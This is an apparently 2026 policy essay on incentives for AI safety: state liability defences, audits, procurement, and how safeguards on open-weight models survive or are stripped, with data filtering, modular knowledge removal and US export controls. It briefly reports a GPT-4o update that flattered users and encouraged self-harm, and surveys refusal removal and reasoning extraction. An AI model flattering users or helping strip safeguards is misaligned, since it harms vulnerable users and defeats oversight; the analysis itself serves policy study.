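Texas has had a law of this kind in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through testing, including attacks by its own red team. It can also escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The Act names guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency.

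The Act's defence doesn't protect a company that follows the NIST framework if a newspaper or a customer's lawsuit brings its violation to light. Lawyers often leave out this limit when they describe the defence as one for companies that follow NIST.

The defence also has little to protect companies from, because most of the Act's bans apply only to intentional conduct, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. A travel agency whose chatbot treats some customers unfairly by accident has probably not broken the Act. The defence is more useful to a large company that finds one of its teams has built something forbidden.

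The state's attorney general, who has almost sole power to enforce the Act, must give even a company without a framework 60 days' notice before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if it fixes the problem in that time, documents the repair and makes any necessary changes to its policies. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it couldn't. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

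The Act also protects a company from liability when another person uses its system in a forbidden way, even if the company has no safeguards. An open-weight provider that did nothing to prevent misuse gets the same protection as one that trained its model carefully.

Connecticut offers a better-designed defence than Texas, in a law that has been taking effect in stages since October 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a company must find the violation through red-teaming, fix it within 60 days, notify the attorney general and comply with a recognised framework. In Texas, testing alone would be enough. Connecticut's law therefore gives companies more reason to follow good procedures, test their systems and fix the problems they find.

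Both defences remove a reason not to test. A company that tests its own chatbot by attacking it and records a serious fault has created evidence that someone could later use against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing. That advice no longer makes sense if finding the fault protects the company.

Companies can't be sure these rewards will last. Colorado's first AI Act included a defence tied to risk frameworks, but the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new compliance deadline. When the governor of Texas signed his state's law, he warned that Congress might block states from enforcing such rules.

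### Independent verification

Some states are considering rewarding companies whose AI products pass an outside assessment. Connecticut will set safety goals and authorise private organisations to run voluntary assessments of whether AI products meet them. According to Fathom, which campaigns for this model, companies that pass will earn a seal of approval and evidence to support them in court. The pilot will begin in July 2027.

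California passed two related laws in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for verification organisations and a register of auditors, but does not mention a legal defence for companies that pass verification. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until January 2029 to set up the register. OpenAI supported the laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard.

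The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether such a framework is feasible. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) overstates this by counting Virginia as another state that has one.

### Government purchasing

Governments can also reward safety when they buy AI. StateScoop reports that California now requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask sellers of language models for documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies, although its aim was political neutrality, not safety.

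Government purchasing rules can cover open-weight models, since the purchasing agency can demand test results from whoever builds the application. The rules can also affect private customers, because a supplier may find it cheaper to sell everyone the version it built for the government. But a supplier can also include the safeguards only in the government version. Researchers could find out which happens by comparing the settings that the same supplier uses for public and private customers, but no such comparison appears to exist.

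### Who can claim each reward

| Reward | Who can claim it | Position in December 2026 | Effect on open-weight models run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's copyright promise | Commercial customers of the covered services | Available since 2023 | None |
| EU open-source exemption | Providers of qualifying models without systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | Helps the provider, whatever developers do with their copies |
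| EU Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | May improve the model before release |
| Texas defence | Companies that build or use AI systems in the state | In force | Available if the developer can show how it found the violation |
| Connecticut defence | Companies that build, integrate or use covered systems | Taking effect in stages | Available on stricter conditions |
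| Connecticut verification | Companies that volunteer and pass | Pilot due in July 2027 | Possible if the assessor can inspect the application |
| California's purchasing rules | Companies selling AI to the state | Already tightened | Possible for applications the state buys |

There is no good published evidence that any of these rewards led developers to keep more safeguards. The state laws are too new for much evidence to exist, but Microsoft has had three years of customer data.

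The laws can influence how a private copy of an open-weight model is used only when an identifiable company with something to lose is running it. They give no incentive to a fraudster running the same model at home, who will never seek a legal defence or apply for a state contract.

### Paperwork without safety

Companies may respond to such rewards by collecting the documents and changing nothing else, depending on what the reward requires. Microsoft's filters block some output whether or not the developer cares about copyright. Its requirement for a test report is easier to satisfy without reducing copying, because the published conditions set no maximum rate of copying and the developer hands over the report only after a claim. Requiring a risk framework is weaker still, since a company can assign responsibilities, hold meetings and write policies without making its chatbot any safer.

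Even a requirement to run a filter can reward a bad one. Llama Guard 4 missed far more harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard in tests by Waibl and colleagues. Both would satisfy a law that required only "a filter", so developers would have no legal reason to pick the better one. Microsoft avoids this by naming its own filters. A legislature can't sensibly name a product, but it could require a minimum detection rate on a test that companies haven't seen and set a limit on wrongly blocked requests.

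Paperwork still has some value. The Texas attorney general can ask a company under investigation for its system's known limitations, its performance measures and the safeguards it uses after launch. To prepare those records honestly, a company has to find this information out. Records also make it easier to prove that a company lied.

Outside auditors could check whether the documents match the product, but the company usually pays them and may choose them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach using about $400,000 of computing credits paid for by OpenAI, whose models had caused the breach. METR may have been fair, but an auditor that depends on a company for access and money has a reason to avoid offending it. If passing is rewarded, the company also has a reason to look for a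 lenient auditor. A state could weaken both incentives by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

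## Whether safeguards survive modification

A developer may choose an open-weight model for its safeguards and still deploy something less safe, because anyone can modify the model after release. Developers can download thousands of models that have had their original refusals removed, though these are a small share of all published models. Safeguards last longer when the model never learned the dangerous material, but this approach works better for some subjects than others, and few providers report much about it.

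### How safeguards are lost

Developers can weaken safeguards by accident. Suppose the travel agency trains an open-weight model further on old customer emails, none of them harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites experiments in which training on harmless data made models more likely to give harmful answers. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also weaken its safeguards. The agency probably wouldn't notice, because the chatbot would still answer customers properly and the test results on the model card are for the original model.

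Other people remove safeguards on purpose. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money. They note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, and that hundreds of versions with refusals removed have appeared since its release.

A provider can't undo changes that others make to a model once its weights are public. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Open-weight models also often pass through several hands before they reach an application. A developer at the end of the chain may not know that the model has lost some of its refusals, just as they may not know that someone dropped licence terms along the way.

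### How many modified models there are

People who publish models without refusals usually call them "uncensored", which makes them easy to search for. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted the ones published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched for keywords typical of such models and for the work of known producers, then used a language model to sort 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Another 725 entries were combinations of models or training datasets.

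For comparison, Wu and colleagues' study of popular Hugging Face models found 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site in late February 2026. Uncensored models, not counting the datasets, were therefore about one in 220 of the total. Their share of language models must be higher, because the total includes models for images, speech and other tasks.

The supply of uncensored models is growing quickly. Producers published about 89 original ones a month until late 2025, when new software made them much easier to produce, and about 338 a month after that.

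Downloads are harder to compare. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 such models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That is nearly a fifth of the 942 million downloads that Alibaba's Qwen family had reached by February 2026, which would suggest considerable demand.

But the figure of 179 million downloads is probably too high. About 20 million of those were of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model released without safety training, so nobody had removed safeguards from it. The ten most downloaded models accounted for at least 43 million downloads, or about a quarter of the total, so a typical uncensored model gets far fewer than 15,461. By contrast, Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for the larger gpt-oss model alone.

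Hugging Face's figures also miss some demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Of these, 43% mentioned a separate registry for running models on one's own computer, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, found that Hugging Face downloads and other usage data show similar trends. This supports using the downloads to compare large model families, but it is weaker evidence for uncensored models, which people may get mostly from elsewhere.

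Ease of use seems to matter more than the supply of uncensored models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, and the rise started before the surge in new uncensored models. One model family powered 30% of the applications, mainly because developers could install it with a single command. Developers who want safeguards removed apparently respond to convenience much as other developers do.

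### What the counts say about retention

These counts suggest that few of the people who publish models set out to remove refusals, which is mildly encouraging for retention. But they count published models, not deployments, and they miss at least three groups:

- Developers who never installed a filter, or switched it off, leave no trace on Hugging Face.
- Developers who weakened a model's refusals by accident don't call the result "uncensored", so a keyword search won't find it.
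- Companies that modify a model privately have no reason to publish it.

Retention could therefore be much lower than the counts suggest. Researchers could measure it by taking a random sample of ordinary derivatives, such as models trained for customer service or translation, and comparing how often each one and its parent refuse the same harmful requests. Casper and colleagues note that testing thousands of models is still difficult, partly because the models differ so much in design.

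Retention also matters much less for deliberate misuse, because everyone who wants a model without safeguards can use the same modified copy. If 99% of developers kept a model's refusals and one person published a version without them, the 20 misusers in the worked example at the start could all use that version. Winning more customers may even make it more likely that someone publishes such a version. 10a Labs thinks people modify Qwen models mainly because the models are widely used, so a safer model that became equally popular would probably be modified too.

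Hosting platforms can make stripped models harder to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for all audiences. Bengio and colleagues think removing models from such platforms would significantly hinder many casual misusers, but not determined ones. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so platforms could start with those. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies often remain under other accounts and on other sites.

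The counts are weak evidence of harm. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud and malware but also content that specifically exploits the lack of guardrails. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, or seven each on average, so many may have hardly any users. Some people also have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, such as the security teams whose requests hosted models refused.

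The harm an uncensored model can do also depends on its ability. About 41% of the uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A model of that size can write a convincing scam email, but it is much less likely to help with a sophisticated attack. The harm is well documented for synthetic child sexual abuse material, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools.

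### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse doesn't erase what it knows, so anyone who removes the refusals can get the dangerous answers again. Researchers have tried to make refusals and other safeguards added late in training harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences has survived only several hundred steps of hostile training by outside testers, where a step is one update to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

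Providers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. Researchers from the University of Oxford, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text that could help with biological weapons (University of Oxford, 2025). When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with defences added later. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

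The filter also used little computing power, less than 1% of the amount used to train the model. But it removed many harmless documents, which a provider that wants its model to be good at biology might consider a serious drawback even if the model's average scores don't change.

Resistance to 10,000 training steps may offer less protection than it seems to. Casper, who worked on both the experiment and the review, and his colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable training text, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

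A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. In the Oxford experiment, the models could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put the relevant text in the prompt. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine to supply the missing information. A model that knows nothing about a subject might search for it badly, as a human beginner would, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

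Filtering works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can have a lasting effect, while removing toxic language or a very narrow topic does not. Results differ even within biology, where OpenAI's researchers found one version of the biosecurity filter for gpt-oss ineffective. Providers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

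Hacking is especially difficult to guard against because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows how much hacking ability one provider could remove without making its product worse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public version, Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

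Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin reports Moonshot's results for other models on the same test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
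| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so the public still got a much better hacking tool than before. The main reason is probably that models learn to exploit flaws by practicing coding. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also built by training Kimi K3 further, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned.

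The benefit to the public depends on what else attackers can download. Someone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's model, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. Compared with that alternative, Moonshot withheld 4.8 percentage points, not 9.5. This fits its stated aim of avoiding extending what the best models can do in cyberattacks, rather than making its own model harmless.

Even so, the change was more substantial than Kimi K3's safeguards, which didn't stop that model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested it. An attacker who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can't restore the missing skill by removing refusals alone. Further training might restore some of it, but Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much.

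The removal doesn't seem to have made the model worse at ordinary coding. Constantin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Developers could therefore choose it for its coding ability and get the weaker hacking skills without asking for them, which is how attraction is supposed to work. It is less clear whether removing enough to hinder attackers would leave the model as good at coding.

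### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering gives every user the same model, so even a vaccine laboratory gets one without the virology knowledge. A provider that wanted a separate version for the laboratory would have to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The team came mostly from AE Studio, a technology company, and worked with researchers at Anthropic.

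Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always changes, while the rest of the model changes only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in its own module. The output of each layer is

h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N·E_N(x),

where x is the input, E₁ is the main part of the layer and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A provider could serve a vetted laboratory with the virology module on and everyone else with it off. For an open-weight release, it could delete the module from the files.

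Roland and colleagues measured how much a model knew about a subject by how well it predicted text on that subject. A score of 1 means the model did as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means it did only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Scores for a removed subject stay well above zero because general knowledge of language helps predict any text.

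In a first test on children's stories, with story topics in place of dangerous subjects, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately trained, filtered models. The researchers then trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again came close to the filtered models on what it kept and what it removed. Producing five versions took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM, whose four modules can also be switched on in any of 16 combinations.

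GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Its average score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). A filter leaves unlabelled virology papers in the general data, so the model learns from them. With GRAM, much of that knowledge apparently still ends up in the virology module. This could be a large advantage in practice, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

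The evidence is preliminary. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge with about half a million tokens of text per subject, compared with up to 300 million in the Oxford experiment, so a determined attacker might recover much more of it. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone carry out an attack. If a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, as hacking does with programming, a module may separate them no better than a filter does.

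Roland and colleagues also didn't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes a related design that addresses this problem. The provider keeps the sensitive parts attached during chatbot training, so that they absorb most of what the model learns about dangerous subjects, and removes them just before release. The paper reports that the dangerous knowledge doesn't return to the rest of the model during this training.

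If either method works at full scale, a provider could publish a safer model and still sell the complete one to customers it has vetted. The provider would lose less business than it would by filtering, and security teams would have less reason to look for a stripped model. But it would have to guard the complete version closely, because one leaked copy could give everyone access to what was removed.

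### What providers report

Casper and colleagues searched the documentation for popular open-weight models for information about safeguards that are hard to remove. In October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models that year, and examined the most downloaded model from each.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
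|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Even the six are weaker examples than they first appear. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the subject between one and three sentences, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section on it. Some of the six described the data for later safety training but not the removal of dangerous material from the original data, and that removal seems to be what makes a safeguard last. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures.

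OpenAI ran the only tampering test. Before releasing gpt-oss, it trained versions of the model to be as harmful as possible, and Bengio and colleagues report that these versions did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. This test is more useful to the public than a refusal rate because it estimates what the model could do after someone removes its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues did not judge how well any of the measures worked, and a provider may take measures that it doesn't report. Their survey is also more than a year old, so it doesn't cover Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the security material. Maier suggests asking other providers to publish the same comparison. Repeating it after hostile training would also help, since a misuser would run the model in that condition.

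Several of these providers, including Alibaba and IBM, have worked on guard models, which a developer can leave out. Working on guards makes commercial sense because a guard can keep the travel agency's chatbot from embarrassing it, while the agency gains almost nothing if a copy that a stranger has stripped of safeguards contains less knowledge about viruses. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. Developers' preferences alone are unlikely to create those incentives.

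## Attraction compared with restriction

Restriction is the obvious alternative when developers' preferences don't make AI safer. The US government tried or considered several kinds of restriction in 2026, and the results give some evidence of who each kind can reach.

### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | How it works | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to certain countries | Labs and governments that need foreign chips to train large models | Anyone using a model that already exists |
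| Bans on particular models | Companies or public bodies may not use named models | Law-abiding organisations in the country | Criminals, and everyone abroad |
| Limits on release | A provider or government delays a model or decides who may use it | Would-be users of that model | Users of rival models |
| Mandatory testing | Providers may not release a model until it passes safety tests | Providers that want to do business in the country | Providers beyond its reach, and people who modify a model afterwards |

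Chip controls work slowly because they mainly affect models that nobody has trained yet. Someone can run an existing model, stripped of its safeguards, on a laptop without a licence. A ban on use can take effect immediately, but it only affects organisations that obey it.

Providers sometimes limit release themselves. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding software flaws. Two people told CNBC that by July 2026 the US government was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Voluntary limits are easy to undercut, since one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

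The United States has no mandatory testing of this kind. A White House framework from August 2026 lets companies submit closed-weight models for government review before release. The framework is voluntary and excludes open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate may face export controls.

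### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials had been considering action against Chinese open-weight models for about a year before the dispute became public. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations.
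- Commerce would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.
- American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Security agencies would publish a warning about Chinese labs.

Officials who did not want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

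Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. One independent index ranked it third in the world, and its low price revived interest in a ban. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. According to CTech, Moonshot denied relying on distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

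Distillation is common. Administration officials accepted it as normal when it was small-scale or authorised, but treated large-scale copying through fraudulent accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

On 24 July about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI had signed, but Anthropic had not. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that develops and shares security tools for AI.

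The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models, and by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight provider on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November officials were considering the milder step of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

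Disclosure would put pressure on companies that use Chinese models, whether or not those models are safe. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, says it substantially retrained its copy of Alibaba's Qwen for safety, accuracy and neutrality. An American company that retrained Qwen this way would have to make the same disclosure as one that used it unchanged, while a company using an unsafe American model would not have to disclose anything.

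### The case for open weights

The letter's most persuasive argument is that, because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability that they can adapt and run themselves, as Hugging Face did after its July breach. The signatories added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can examine an open-weight model and repair its faults. They admitted that nobody can recall published weights, but thought this didn't justify banning them.

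The evidence only partly supports the claim that openness makes AI safer, because public weights help people remove safeguards as well as test them.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is an example of attraction because it gives developers free tools they have their own reasons to use. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a file format that prevents model weights from carrying hidden code, a way to verify agents' identities, and software that looks for exploitable bugs. These tools mostly protect the organisations that install them. They do little to stop someone from using an open-weight model against other people, except by making the targets harder to attack.

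Many supporters of open weights also profit from them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. DoorDash, which signed the letter and joined the alliance, uses Chinese models. The signatories also asked policymakers to expand start-ups' access to computing power and invest in shared datasets, which would directly help many of the signatories.

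OpenAI's signature is more surprising because the company sells access to closed models. One anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies propose a ban on open-weight models to the administration every three to five months. OpenAI's public support for open weights is evidence against this claim, though a company can sign a popular letter and lobby against its position in private.

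### Anthropic's position

In late July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. That government could keep its most dangerous model secret, so barring American firms from using its published models would not prevent this.

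Amodei also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because providers lose control of them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks, so a ban on business use wouldn't stop the attackers. In the worked example at the start, such a ban would affect some of the 10,000 ordinary deployments and none of the 20 deliberate misusers.

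He supports three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. Governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while mounting a defence could take years. Software companies can often release a fix within days, so evidence from cybersecurity may not apply to biology. Amodei wants to settle the question for each model by testing it before release.

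These proposals would also help Anthropic commercially. Chinese open-weight models are among its cheapest competitors, and limits on chips and distillation would slow their development without a ban. Large companies can more easily afford compulsory testing, although Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. His opposition to a ban is more credible than his support for chip controls, because a ban would have protected Anthropic from competition.

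In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) uses a similar argument against closed models. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He writes that a provider can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is probably right about determined attackers, who can download another model. It is less convincing about casual misusers, who often use whatever hosted chatbot is at hand.

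### Whether chip controls slow Chinese labs

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The controls didn't prevent Moonshot, a Chinese lab, from building a very capable model, Kimi K3, but they may have delayed its release or made it less capable.

In July's official tests, Kimi K3 was still well behind leading American models in cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, TechInformed reports. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the American models achieved full exploits on 20 and Kimi K3 on none, according to The Decoder. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an earlier British assessment that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Nobody knows how much of these gaps is due to chips.

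Controls may also encourage efficiency. One observer told DW that the controls had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models with two to three trillion.

Smuggling weakens the controls, though nobody knows by how much. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, more than twice the 2,048 slightly weaker ones that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. American prosecutors broke up that network, but other known cases went unpunished, according to AsiaOne.

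Chinese labs could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.
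- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a standard measure of chips' computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach this limit.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American customers.

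A Chinese lab could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It could use them to run finished models or experiments, but not easily for a large training run, which needs thousands of chips working together. Front companies are another weakness, since a licence depends on what the supplier knows about how the chips will be used.

Most of the effects reported so far are forecasts. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.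 These sources are anonymous, and a company may have reason to exaggerate the rule's effects if it wants the rule relaxed, or to play them down if it wants to reassure investors.

Even if Moonshot's forecast is right, going from a release every six months to one every 12 would raise the average age of its newest public model from three months to six. If each release came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, half the increase in the release interval. Another lab could also release a model in the meantime.

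Three months can still matter if defenders use the time. Suppose the best American models reveal a set of software flaws, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining ones every four months. If attackers must wait g months for an open-weight model that can find the same flaws, the share left for them is

0.5^(g/4).

About 35% would remain after six months and 21% after nine. A delay would help less against biological weapons if an effective defence takes years to prepare.

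### Distillation as a way around the controls

Chinese labs can partly make up for having fewer chips by training their own models on answers from American ones, since a lab pays for an expensive answer once and can use it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on those examples.

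American officials believe large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. People familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. According to Uren, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming distillation.

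If officials are right, the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that hosted providers can slow their rivals without a new law. But the providers' defences can inconvenience honest developers. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a model's conversation history because people had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning. Developers whose applications depend on editing past messages then have a reason to choose another model.

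### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The quickest restriction of 2026 applied to an American company, Anthropic. In June the government told it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect shut both models down. Lawfare later reported that the order came on 12 June and that the models returned on 1 July.

The order immediately stopped anyone from misusing the models through Anthropic's service. It also cut off every legitimate customer, and people intent on misuse could still download another model. No published evidence shows whether it prevented an attack.

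Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the embargo damaged trust in American AI. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when leaks about American surveillance led European customers to look for other suppliers. After the June embargo, the EU's technology chief spoke of "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry also counts about 135 publicly funded projects to build national AI capacity in 46 countries. Governments must have started many of these before June, so the embargo can't explain most of them.

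A travel agency that had built its chatbot on Fable would have needed a replacement immediately, while one using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would have been unaffected. The order therefore gave developers, who value reliability, a reason to choose an open-weight model.

### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

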